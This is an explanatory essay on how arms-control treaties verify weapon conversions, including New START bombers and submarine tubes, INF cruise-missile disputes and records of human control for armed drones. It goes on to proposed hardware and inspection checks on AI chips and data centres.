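The United States also had to reduce the number of launch tubes on its 14 ballistic missile submarines, which carry the Trident II missile. The Navy disabled four of the 24 tubes on each submarine, or 56 in total. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Navy had finished nine submarines by March 2017 and still had 20 tubes to disable on the other five.

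Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, described the method as he understood it in *New START controversies* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2018). The Navy removed the gas generator, which pushes the missile out of the tube, and bolted the cover shut. In his view, reversing these steps "may not be a trivial procedure", but the tube could still hold a missile.

New START's protocol also let an owner reduce a tube's height or diameter until the owner's smallest submarine-launched missile no longer fitted, a method closer to the concrete used in the Russian silos. One reader of Podvig's site objected that concrete would affect a submarine's buoyancy, and Podvig replied that the Navy would not have to fill the whole tube. The protocol let an owner choose any procedure on the list, so the Navy could use the cheaper method.

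The treaty allowed converted and working tubes on the same submarine. The United States had to show Russian inspectors one of each so they could learn the difference, and the converted tubes remained open to inspection for the rest of the treaty's term.

| Conversion | Physical change | What inspectors could check | What reversal would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 silos (START II, never in force) | Five metres of concrete and a narrow ring | The pour, the depth before and after, and the ring | Breaking out the concrete, cutting out the ring and building new missiles |
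| B-1B | Missile wiring, power and control box removed from the external hardpoints | A first example, then up to three aircraft a year | New wiring and control equipment |
| B-52H | Code switch, interconnection box and connectors removed, wires capped | A first example, then up to two converted aircraft per base inspection | Refitting the parts |
| Trident II tubes | Gas generator removed and cover bolted | A converted tube beside a working one, then further inspections | Refitting the generator, unbolting the cover and loading a missile |

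### Russia's objection

New START's limits took effect on 5 February 2018. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed. In *New START Data*, Kristensen (2017) attributes the final American reductions to the converted bombers and the closed submarine tubes.

Russia said it could not confirm that the 56 tubes and 41 B-52Hs, including some bombers in storage, had become incapable of nuclear use. If all 97 still counted, the American total would have been 897, about 12 per cent over the limit. The Russian Foreign Ministry called the conversions "manipulations" in a comment carried by TASS, the Russian state news agency. In October it complained that the United States had acted unilaterally and said of the declared total, "We cannot verify that" (TASS, 2018).

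Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov put a number on the danger in February 2019. MPR News' *Russian official* (2019) quotes him as saying that the converted weapons could carry 1,286 warheads in the worst case, and that the United States had refused to discuss a verifiable way to rule out reconversion. His figure is close to what a simple calculation gives. The START treaties credited a Trident II missile with eight warheads, and a B-52H can carry 20 cruise missiles, so the total would be

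56 × 8 + 41 × 20 = 1,268.

New START would have counted the same weapons as only 489 warheads, because it counted each bomber as a single warhead. Ryabkov's estimate also assumes that the United States had enough cruise missiles to fill the bombers, which is doubtful.

### The American reply

Podvig reports that the United States argued that the treaty did not explicitly require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russia could inspect the tubes and aircraft while the treaty was in force to check that nobody had restored them.

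The US government's commentary on New START supports both. It repeatedly describes later inspections as a way to confirm that converted weapons "have not been reconverted". Russia could make up to six inspections of four submarines that the United States had converted to carry conventional cruise missiles. It could also ask for a second look at five old missile silos in California that now held missile defence interceptors. The negotiators would have had little reason to include these repeat checks if every conversion had to be permanent.

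Russia could point to another part of the treaty, which required that the other party be able to confirm the results of the procedure. Podvig takes this to mean that Russia had to agree that the procedure worked. At first he thought Russia probably had a point, and suggested that a tube that could still hold a missile should count as an empty launcher. He became less sure after a reader directed him to the protocol's list of methods. The treaty required a demonstration if a procedure was unclear, but did not require that the demonstration convince the other party.

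Podvig also understood that the negotiators left out more specific procedures partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversion and elimination under the first START treaty. If so, Russia helped create the flexibility it later objected to.

The United States had the better case on the treaty's wording, but neither side persuaded the other. In 2017 they considered a joint statement recording their disagreement, but never issued it. In its 2020 compliance report, the US government considered both countries fully compliant, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* (2023) still listed the conversions among the issues Russia could pursue if the treaty resumed.

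By then the promise of inspections had lost most of its value. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. According to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the United States responded by withholding its data from 1 March and its notifications from 1 June. Russia was partly responsible for losing its own right to inspect. But the episode shows a weakness in any conversion that depends on repeat inspections. The assurance ends when the inspections do, and the parties are most likely to stop them when relations are bad.

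### The cost of restoring the B-52H

Russia was right that the B-52H conversion was easy to reverse. The Air Force later estimated that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 of the aircraft would cost $4.5 million, or roughly $150,000 each (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). Brian Knight, an official in the B-52 programme office, told reporters that "we know how to do it and it's relatively easy".

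Restoring a B-52H's nuclear capability would cost less than half of what the Air Force once planned to spend on strakelets for the same model, even before adjusting for inflation.

Knight declined to describe the work in detail, so the estimate may leave out crew training or certifying each aircraft for nuclear weapons. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, had argued in June that reconversion would add expense and could interrupt the B-52's other upgrades. The Air Force answered part of that concern by suggesting it could do the work during planned maintenance, but its officials warned that this would take some planning because they usually set the maintenance schedule two years ahead.

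A defence law that President Biden signed on 23 December 2024 allows the Air Force to "reconvert the B-52 bombers" it had modified for the treaty (section 1626, quoted in Scappatura and Tanter 2026, *After New START*). The law does not require reconversion, but if the Air Force goes ahead, it must begin no later than 30 days after New START expires and finish by the end of 2029. TWZ reports that the provisions did not indicate how long the work would take. That is hard to reconcile with the quoted deadlines, though they do not show how many hours each aircraft needs.

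The law also does not specify which aircraft it covers. Of the 41 converted bombers, Scappatura and Tanter count 30 in the active fleet, 10 in long-term storage and one lost in an accident. Undoing the conversion of the 30 active aircraft would raise the nuclear-capable B-52 fleet from 46 to 76. Including the stored aircraft would add as many as 10 more, but the Air Force would first have to make them fit to fly.

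New START expired on 5 February 2026. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) declared that neither party had any remaining obligations under the treaty. Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year, but the United States did not formally answer. The offer did not include inspections, so even if the United States had accepted, Russia would have had to judge the converted bombers from a distance.

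Soon after the treaty expired, Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers, told TWZ that it could make all 76 B-52Hs nuclear-capable if the president ordered it. The command declined to comment on the current state of its forces. At that point the US government had announced no plan to restore the 30 aircraft.

Restoring the converted B-52s would not immediately add much firepower. The air-launched cruise missile is the only nuclear weapon the B-52 is authorised to carry. Scappatura and Tanter cite an estimate of about 500 of these missiles for the whole force, while the 46 bombers that are already nuclear-capable could carry 920. More nuclear-capable bombers would give commanders spare aircraft and more bases to fly from, but the United States would need more missiles to arm the larger force fully. A replacement missile is in development, so this limit may not last.

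### New pylons on the B-1B

The B-1B's old hardpoints are also coming back into use, though for conventional weapons. Casem's *Expanded carriage demonstration showcases possible B-1B capability* describes an earlier Air Force demonstration in which a B-1B carried an inert conventional missile on one of these hardpoints. An officer said six of the eight hardpoints were still usable. With external weapons and a larger internal bay, the aircraft might carry 40 weapons instead of 24. He said the new capability would be conventional only, to stay within New START.

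Boeing has since been designing a pylon to hold several kinds of large weapon, possibly including hypersonic missiles. Boeing's *New B-1 carriage design opens the door to more missions* (2026) reports that engineers completed the preliminary design review in May 2026. The pylon uses six hardpoints originally meant for nuclear cruise missiles. Engineers must finish the design, modify aircraft and run more tests before the Air Force can field it.

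A hardpoint supports a weapon's weight but does not determine its type of warhead. To return the B-1B to a nuclear role, the Air Force would also need a suitable nuclear weapon, equipment to control and arm it, nuclear certification, trained crews and secure storage at the bases. Neither Boeing nor the Air Force has said that the pylon project would provide any of these. The project is evidence that the START conversion left the B-1B's structure intact, as Stupic had already acknowledged, but it is not evidence that the bomber is returning to a nuclear role.

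A cautious Russian planner might still see the pylons as a step in that direction. Modern conventional missiles usually need power and data from the aircraft, so the new installation will probably replace some of what the Air Force removed. It will also make a B-1B with large missiles under its body a normal sight. A satellite photograph of one will no longer be strong evidence that something has changed, and an analyst will need to know what is inside the missile.

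### Incapacity, warning time or a lower count

Of the four conversions, only that of the Russian silos would have been close to permanent. Russia could still in principle have broken up the concrete, so the main benefit to the United States would have been plenty of warning. Observers would have had many chances to notice heavy work at dozens of silos and the production of a new generation of very large missiles.

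Undoing the B-1B conversion would give a shorter warning, though nobody has published a figure. Engineers who wanted to use the hardpoints again, and had no treaty violation to hide, had to work around the missing wiring, power and control equipment. Their experience is better evidence of difficulty than an official's assurance during an inspection, because they had every reason to look for an easy solution.

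For the B-52H, the United States mainly gained a lower count. The deadline at the end of 2029 might suggest a warning of almost four years, but it probably reflects the maintenance schedule more than the work itself. If n aircraft need restoring, each takes time t, and workshops can handle s at once, the job takes about

nt/s.

If each aircraft took a week and workshops could handle five at a time, thirty aircraft would take six weeks. These numbers are invented, but they show how much faster an urgent programme could be than one that waits for routine maintenance. Undoing the Trident conversion would probably give similar warning, because a submarine would have to spend time in port while workers reopened its tubes, and the Navy would need extra missiles to put in them.

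The conversions still benefited both countries. While inspections continued, Russia could check that the converted aircraft were not ready for nuclear missions, and the United States could keep 30 active bombers for conventional wars without giving up 30 other launchers. Without a cheap conversion, the United States might have refused such low limits or asked for higher ones. The change also outlasted the treaty, since each converted B-52H remains conventional-only until someone refits the parts.

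How permanent a conversion should be also depends on what other ways the owner has to add weapons. Podvig points out that the United States could add many warheads to its existing missiles whether or not it reopened the submarine tubes. For example, TWZ reports that the Air Force has 400 Minuteman III ICBMs with one warhead each, and that the missile originally carried three. Loading three on every missile would add 800 warheads, although some missiles would need new parts and the Air Force would need enough suitable warheads. Pouring concrete into 56 submarine tubes would not have prevented this. Permanence mattered more for the SS-18 silos, because START II was meant to eliminate heavy missiles, and 90 easily reopened silos would have been the most obvious way to bring them back.

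## Weapons that differ only in wiring or software

An inspector who knew the B-52H well could check whether its code switch was missing, but inspectors had less to look at on a cruise missile. Negotiators wanted to limit cruise missiles by range and sometimes by warhead, neither of which is visible from the outside. Two missiles of the same shape and size could have very different ranges, or one could carry a nuclear warhead and the other a conventional one.

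### How far a cruise missile can fly

A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that flies into its target. In the 1970s the United States developed versions for bombers, submarines and ground launchers, all with the same engine and guidance system. According to Huisken's *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (1980), nobody could reliably work out a missile's range or warhead from its appearance, its test flights or the vehicle that carried it.

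A test flight shows only that a missile can fly at least that far, since it may have come down with fuel left. Range also depends on speed and altitude. Lewis and Postol (1992), in *Long-range Nuclear Cruise Missiles and Stability*, calculated that the American Tomahawk could fly about 2,650 kilometres at a fast cruise just above the sea, and about 4,600 kilometres at an altitude of 6 kilometres and its most economical speed. The official figure was 2,500 kilometres, which allowed for detours and other inefficiencies.

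In January 1976 American negotiators proposed a separate maximum range for each version of the cruise missile: 300 miles if launched from the ground, 1,200 from the sea and 1,500 from the air. Huisken points out that nobody could have verified these limits, because the three versions might have looked identical even under close examination.

The SALT II treaty instead used a single threshold of 600 kilometres. It defined range as the distance a missile could cover before its fuel ran out, measured along its path over the ground. Flying in circles over a test site would therefore not disguise a long flight. Under the type rule, an owner could exempt a short-range version of a long-range missile only by giving it a visibly different design.

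Unarmed drones raised a similar problem, because an owner could put a warhead in one. If a party tested a drone as a weapon, all drones of that type counted as weapons. The treaty also banned converting drones into long-range cruise missiles, or the missiles into drones. Without the second ban, a party could have declared a missile to be a drone and easily changed it back later.

SALT II defined cruise missiles as weapon carriers, without mentioning nuclear weapons, so conventional missiles counted too. This made verification easier by avoiding the problem of identifying warheads, but it was unpopular with people who wanted large numbers of conventional missiles. James Schlesinger, the US defence secretary until November 1975, had resisted concessions on cruise missiles for that reason.

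START's special counting rules for bombers covered only nuclear cruise missiles, so the type of warhead again determined whether the rules applied. Lewis and Postol report that the United States had converted some of its nuclear air-launched missiles into conventional ones, and that nobody could tell the two kinds apart in flight. START did not limit sea-launched cruise missiles. Instead, each side promised to declare every year how many long-range nuclear ones it planned to deploy, but neither had a right to check the other's declarations.

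The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 instead banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever their warhead, but did not restrict sea- or air-launched missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. A Tomahawk was therefore legal on a ship, but the ground-launched version was not. Observers no longer had to identify the warhead, but they had to decide what counted as a ground launcher.

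### A ship's launcher on land

The Mk 41 is a block of vertical cells from which US Navy ships fire several kinds of missile. These include Tomahawks and the SM-3, which intercepts ballistic missiles. The United States also installed the Mk 41 on land at Aegis Ashore, its missile-defence site at Deveselu in Romania, which became operational in May 2016. It planned a similar site at Redzikowo in Poland, and each site was to hold 24 interceptors. A Missile Defense Agency fact sheet, *Aegis Ashore*, describes the launching system and computers as similar to those on the Navy's new destroyers.

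Before the Romanian site opened, Russia's Foreign Ministry objected that the Mk 41 could launch intermediate-range cruise missiles, so a land-based version might violate the INF Treaty (quoted in the Kyiv Post's *Russia denies violating medium range missile treaty with US*). In 2014 the Arms Control Association found it unclear whether the United States would modify the launcher to remove that ability.

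The United States answered that the rest of the installation could not support Tomahawk. The Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty* quotes Brian McKeon, a Pentagon official, as conceding that the system "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser". But he said it lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment to launch a land-attack missile. The State Department repeated this in December 2017.

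The United States also had a legal argument. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* reads the INF Treaty as counting a launcher only if somebody had fired a banned missile from it on land. Nobody had done so with a Mk 41 while the treaty was in force. A rule based on tests is easy to apply, but it ignores a capability that the owner has tested elsewhere, in this case at sea.

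The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. On 18 August the United States fired a cruise missile from San Nicolas Island in California that hit a target more than 500 kilometres away, according to *DOD Conducts Ground-launched Cruise Missile Test* (Howe, 2019). *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test* (Dahlgren, 2019) identifies the missile as a Tomahawk fired from a Mk 41 launcher. The Pentagon appeared to have bolted the launcher to a lorry trailer.

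Vladimir Putin overstated the case when he responded that the test "fully justifies the claims made by Russia" (quoted in Interfax's *U.S. missile test gives irrefutable evidence Americans violated INF Treaty*). The United States had never denied that a Mk 41 with the right equipment could fire a Tomahawk, and the test didn't show what equipment was in Romania. But it supported Russia's worry that the missing parts were easy to add, and the Federation of American Scientists considered the engineering simple. The test took place 16 days after the treaty ended, but the work took longer than that. PISM's *U.S. Development of Intermediate-Range Missiles after Its Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* notes that preparatory research had begun in late 2017.

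If the United States had run the same test while the treaty was in force, a type rule would probably have made the launchers in Romania count as well. The restriction on testing therefore had some value, even though it could not show what was inside the building.

A physical difference would have given Russia more direct evidence, but the narrow ring and raised floor planned for the Russian silos would not have worked. The SM-3 interceptor is slightly longer than a Tomahawk cruise missile and about as wide at its base, so a cell that holds an SM-3 also has room for a Tomahawk. Any useful difference would have had to be in the connectors, control equipment or software, and Russia would have needed access to check it.

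The United States had reasons to refuse that access, since the same equipment protects its ships. Shephard Media's *Aegis Ashore returns to service in Romania* reports that the details of a later update were largely secret, and that NATO gave an assurance that the update had added no offensive capability. Even a Russian engineer who had inspected the site before the update would have had only this assurance afterwards. But the Federation of American Scientists doubts that any amount of openness would have satisfied Putin, who seemed to object mainly to there being any missile defences in Europe.

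### Russia's 9M729

The United States had its own complaint about a Russian ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. According to the U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), American officials began raising concerns about the missile in 2013, and Russia denied for more than four years that it existed. VOA, the U.S. government's international broadcaster, counted more than 30 meetings about the missile, and six meetings of technical experts.

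On 23 January 2019 the Russian defence ministry showed foreign officers and journalists a launcher and the missile's launch tube near Moscow. It gave the maximum range as 480 kilometres, just below the treaty's threshold of 500, and said the missile was longer than an older, permitted model because it had a larger warhead. The United States stayed away, arguing that a stationary display could not show how far the missile flew. The objection was sound, because a launch tube does not reveal how much fuel the missile holds, and Lewis and Postol's figures for the Tomahawk show that changing only the speed and altitude can alter the range by far more than the 20 kilometres between the stated range and the threshold.

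The American accusation relied on flight tests. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The INF Treaty allowed parties to test sea- and air-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land, so each kind of test could look legal by itself. Together, the tests would have given Russia a tested mobile missile of banned range.

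Outsiders could not check this account, because Coats did not publish the flight data. Podvig, the specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told VOA that the United States could have only "indirect" evidence, such as blueprints, because Russia had not tested the missile far enough to prove a violation. But the Dutch government confirmed a violation from its own intelligence, which makes an American mistake less likely.

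In October 2020 Putin proposed mutual inspections to settle both disputes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, Russia would let inspectors confirm that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. In return, Russian inspectors would check that the launchers in Romania and Poland could not fire offensive missiles. The Kaliningrad inspections avoided the question of the 9M729's range, since inspectors only had to confirm that the missile was absent. But the missile is mobile, so Russia could have brought it back after they left. The inspections in Romania and Poland would still have required examining hardware and software.

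The two sides never carried out the exchange. In August 2025, Russia ended the unilateral moratorium on deployment it had announced after the treaty collapsed, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia lifts moratorium on deployment of intermediate and shorter range missiles* (2025).

### When the difference is who decides

A remotely controlled drone attacks when a human operator tells it to, while an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human input. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that the two may look the same from outside, and that autonomy may be just a setting on a remotely controlled weapon.

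The missile disputes suggest four ways to deal with such a difference, and each asks something different of the weapon's owner.

| Method | What it required for missiles | What it would require for armed drones |
|---|---|---|
| Count the whole type | Accepting limits on short-range or conventional missiles that resembled the limited ones | Giving up remotely controlled drones too |
| Restrict testing | Avoiding flights past the threshold, where the other side could observe them | Giving up trials of autonomous attack, which others would have to recognise |
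| Add a physical difference | Building separate designs, and admitting inspectors if the difference was internal | Leaving out hardware that autonomy needs, even if it has other uses |
| Keep records | Trustworthy data on every flight, which outsiders lacked for the 9M729 | Recording every attack and showing some of the records to inspectors |

A limit that covers every weapon of a type, whatever its wiring or software, would be the easiest to verify. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argues that inspectors could check a ban on all armed drones by looking for bomb bays, guns and weapon attachments. But about 40 countries already have armed drones and are unlikely to give them up.

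Inspectors could rely on a physical difference only for simple drones. Kallenborn considers a missing AI chip strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous, but the presence of a chip proves little, because a remotely controlled drone may use it to process images. Inspecting the software would not work much better, because armed forces would consider it too intrusive and, as Altmann points out, could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left.

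### Sealed records of human control

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed that states prove after an attack that a human had ordered it. Inspectors would stop trying to prove that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode.

Their scheme uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The scheme works as follows:

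1. When an operator orders an attack, the control station saves what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
2. A "glass box" at the control station, so called because its hardware and software are public, stores the record's hash and the time of the order.
3. The control station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon. This box separately notes when the weapon fired and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
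4. Inspectors from an international organisation visit periodically to collect the codes and check the boxes.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the original record and calculates its hash again. If the new code matches the stored one, nobody has altered the record.

The order must also come before the shot. If the weapon fired at 12:00:05 and the control station recorded the order at 12:00:07, the order cannot have caused the attack. The copy of the code on the weapon shows that the weapon was in contact with that control station at the time.

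The international organisation would hold only codes, so a spy who stole them would learn nothing about the fighting. In Altmann's later version, the organisation could wait months before asking for a record, until the record no longer had military value. It could pick attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as those involving a reaction too fast for a human.

Random checks could work even in a war with very many drone attacks. Suppose, as an illustration, that 2 per cent of a state's attacks had no human decision behind them and that their records would fail a check. If inspectors examine n random attacks, the chance of finding at least one violation is

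1 − 0.98ⁿ.

The chance is about 64 per cent with 50 checks and about 95 per cent with 150. These figures are almost the same whether the state made 10,000 attacks or a million.

But the calculation assumes that every attack enters the system. A state could also use unregistered drones, whose attacks inspectors would never sample. Kallenborn's suggestion of examining crashed drones would help. Under such a treaty, a wreck with no glass box would be suspicious, and a drone built with no way to receive commands would be strong evidence of autonomy. But some military drones destroy themselves or encrypt their data to prevent such examination.

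Drones that explode on their targets also destroy the second glass box. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station before impact and that the station store both hashes. This preserves the data but loses the independent copy on the weapon. Jamming could create a similar gap in an honest state's records by cutting the link between operator and drone.

A matching hash shows that a record has not changed since somebody sealed it, but cannot show that the recorded scene was genuine. Gubrud and Altmann admit that proving a particular person gave the order is difficult. It is also hard to establish how much that person decided, since an operator might press a button whenever the computer suggests a target. Gubrud and Altmann therefore want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, although a video of somebody's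 hands is weak evidence of that judgement.

The proposal attracted little attention. Gubrud, writing with Altmann, acknowledged this in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014) and argued that inspectors could verify human control even if they could not verify the absence of autonomy. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence later called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended looking for ways to make it verifiable. Altmann thinks the extra equipment would be cheap, since armed forces already record their remote attacks, but in 2024 he listed systematic research on cheating as still to be done.

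A treaty is also unlikely soon. More than 100 states have called for binding rules on autonomous weapons, but 10 oppose them and the UN talks require consensus. Some weapons bans work without verification. Gubrud and Altmann give the example of blinding lasers, which states have generally avoided. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) studied 128 arms control treaties and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Autonomous weapons may be harder to control without verification, because a faster reaction could decide a battle between equal forces.

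Records also provide no warning before an attack. A state could keep perfect records for years, then switch its drones to autonomous attack on the first day of a major war, when it might care little about an inquiry months later. Gubrud and Altmann consider their scheme sufficient for autonomous weapons aimed at people and lesser military targets, but expect strategic weapons to need stronger measures. They also rely on intelligence agencies to notice preparations, because a military will have to test autonomous weapons on a large scale before it can depend on them in battle.

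## Checks built into AI chips and data centres

A large data centre is a better candidate for design verification than a drone, which an operator can switch from remote control to autonomous attack without changing anything an inspector could see. A data centre takes many months to build, its chips are separate objects that inspectors can count, and it uses a lot of electricity. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) measure a data centre's size in H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. They estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts around the clock and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres.

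### A declaration for one data centre

Governments have not yet agreed on a data-centre version of the IAEA's design information questionnaire. The table sketches one for a hypothetical site whose owner says it only runs finished models for users.

| Entry | What the owner might declare | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One hall of 2,000 square metres, with a plan showing what every room is for | Visit during construction, compare the rooms with the plan, and put cameras in rooms that should hold no chips |
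| Power | A 13-megawatt grid connection, with a normal load of about 10 | Read the transformers' ratings, meter the supply and look at the size of the cooling plant |
| Chips | 9,984 H100s in 1,248 servers, with a serial number for each chip | Count the chips and ask to see a random sample of serial numbers |
| Movements | Every arrival, departure and disposal of a chip | Compare the list with suppliers' records and watch the owner destroy old chips |
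| Network | 78 groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a slow link out | Trace the cables, check the switches and log the traffic between groups |
| Permitted work | Answering users' requests with named models, and no training across groups | Compare logs and power readings with the declared work, and rerun samples of it |

The chip count is the easiest entry to check. Baker suggests that inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the owner's list and ask to see those chips. If the owner had secretly moved 1,000 of the 9,984 chips elsewhere, a sample of 22 would have about a 90 per cent chance of including a missing one. If only 100 were missing, inspectors would need a sample of about 230 for the same chance. An owner might claim the missing chips had just left on a lorry, so Baker would require data centres to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it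 on. Inspectors would also watch the exits while they counted, in case staff carried undeclared chips from one room to the next.

Measuring power is a looser check. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 1,248 of them could draw 12.7 megawatts at full load. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate implies 10 megawatts, and the difference could run about 2,700 extra chips. An electricity meter can therefore show that a site is not ten times its declared size, but it cannot replace the count.

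*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats design information verification at data centres as a supplement to other methods. Inspectors could use it to find a hidden room, but walking through the declared rooms would not show them what the chips were computing.

Inspectors could do that with compute accounting, which means estimating how much work the chips did in a month and subtracting the declared work. The made-up site has about 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for all but 5 per cent of them, the remainder would equal 500 chips running all month. As with the plutonium at Rokkasho, the error grows with the size of the operation, so a hundred such sites would leave the work of 50,000 chips unaccounted for.

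Inspectors would test whether the declared work took place by rerunning random pieces of it in a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines, and the owner would control what information left the room. An owner might still cheat by constructing a plausible record of work that its chips never did. Inspectors would also have to establish separately that the models were the declared ones.

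### Checks on the chips

Researchers have proposed several built-in checks. The simplest is a registry of each chip's serial number, owner and location. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in less than a year (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). New chips would be the easiest to register, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

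Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it had located the data centres of only about 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

Attestation would let a chip sign statements about the software it is running. The chip signs with a secret number, called a private key, that the manufacturer puts inside it, and anyone can check the signature without knowing the key. A related feature, secure boot, prevents the chip from starting with unapproved system software. Together, attestation and secure boot could produce a certificate for each job, stating which code and data the chip used.

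Nvidia already sells chips with versions of these features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried some of them in confidential tests with the developer Anthropic. The certificates must be genuine, and there must be one for every job, or the owner could hide forbidden jobs by withholding their certificates. Baker and colleagues outline a way to ensure that none are missing, but doubt that the security features of current chips are robust enough.

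A private key could also help to show roughly where a chip is. A server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance d from the server must satisfy

d ≤ ct/2,

where t is the time for the round trip and c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, and replies to several servers narrow the area. The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows.

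The scheme fails if someone extracts the key, because another computer could then use it to answer from the declared location. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected a version secure against a powerful state to be at least two years away. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for monitoring declared chips as unfinished.

Under offline licensing, a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a new signed permit. An inspectorate could issue permits only after seeing the chip's certificates, so chips in a secret data centre would soon become useless. This goes beyond verification, because whoever signs the permits can shut down another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest a softer version, in which a known group of the owner's chips would issue the permits and inspectors would only watch. Researchers have published designs for licensing,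 but it also requires chips that resist tampering, a problem engineers have not solved.

### Checks around the chips

Seals, cameras and tamper-evident cases would show that somebody had opened a server, but wouldn't prevent it. Most data centres already have security cameras. A tamper-proof case would have to do more, and might need to destroy the chip if someone forced the case open. Baker and colleagues say that engineers still have to design suitable server enclosures.

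A network tap records a random sample of the data that passes between chips or servers. Software compares the sample with what the declared job should produce. The tap is a separate device, so inspectors would not have to trust the owner's chips. Ideally it would sit between chips, but manufacturers often build those connections into the chip's package and would have to redesign the hardware to add a tap. Taps farther out are easier to add but capture less of the traffic. The owner would also have to leave the data unencrypted or share the key, which could make the data easier to steal. In 2025 Baker and colleagues listed both the tap and the analysis software as unsolved research problems.

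A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, combines several of these ideas. Engineers would put a second, secure processor next to the AI chip and enclose both in a tamper-proof case. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job, confirm the chip's location or control which other chips it exchanges data with. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

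FlexHEGs are still at the research stage and have received modest funding. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware checks in general. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether devices outside the chip can verify every kind of chip.

### Labels and missing capabilities

Most of these checks resemble the strakelet on the B-52G more than a functionally related observable difference (FROD). A serial number, a timed reply or a signed statement identifies a chip, its location or its software without reducing what the chip can compute. A signature is much harder to fake than a plain wing, though, as long as the key stays secret. Licensing can stop a chip from working, but the chip keeps its capability, much as the converted B-52Hs kept most of their wiring. Cases and taps help maintain continuity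 of knowledge, as seals and cameras do at a nuclear plant.

Limits on the links between chips come closest to a FROD. Thousands of chips training a large model have to keep exchanging updates to its weights, whereas chips answering a user's question need to send and receive little more than text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links out of it. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits of this type.

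A made-up example shows how much the restriction could slow training. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and an update takes two bytes for each. Each exchange between groups would then be 200 gigabytes and take about 44 hours over a link of 10 megabits per second. A training run with 50,000 exchanges would take about 250 years. The same link could carry 100,000 words of text per second using about half its capacity.

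The restriction weakens if developers learn to train with less communication, as Scher and Thiergart expect them to. If developers needed to exchange updates only once in 500 steps and could compress each update to a quarter of its size, the same run would spend less than seven weeks on communication. Inspectors could not tighten the limit much, because the permitted text already uses half the link's capacity.

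An owner could also easily reverse the restriction by installing faster cables, without building anything new, so inspectors would need seals or cameras on the network equipment. Each group could still do anything 128 chips can do alone, including fine-tuning. A chip that could run models but not train them would be a better FROD. Scher and Thiergart list such chips among the technologies that need early development.

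### Chips that nobody declared

Even a complete set of checks on declared chips would miss chips in a secret data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret data centres the hardest part of the problem, because smaller ones are harder to find.

A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 uses about a megawatt and can use the type of chillers found on hospitals and hotels. A hundred fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning. In one test, software for spotting data centres in satellite pictures found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

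Electricity records also can't reliably identify sites that run AI chips. Even a steady load of 10 megawatts could belong to a paper mill, a university campus or a cryptocurrency mine, and millions of businesses use about as much power as 100 chips would.

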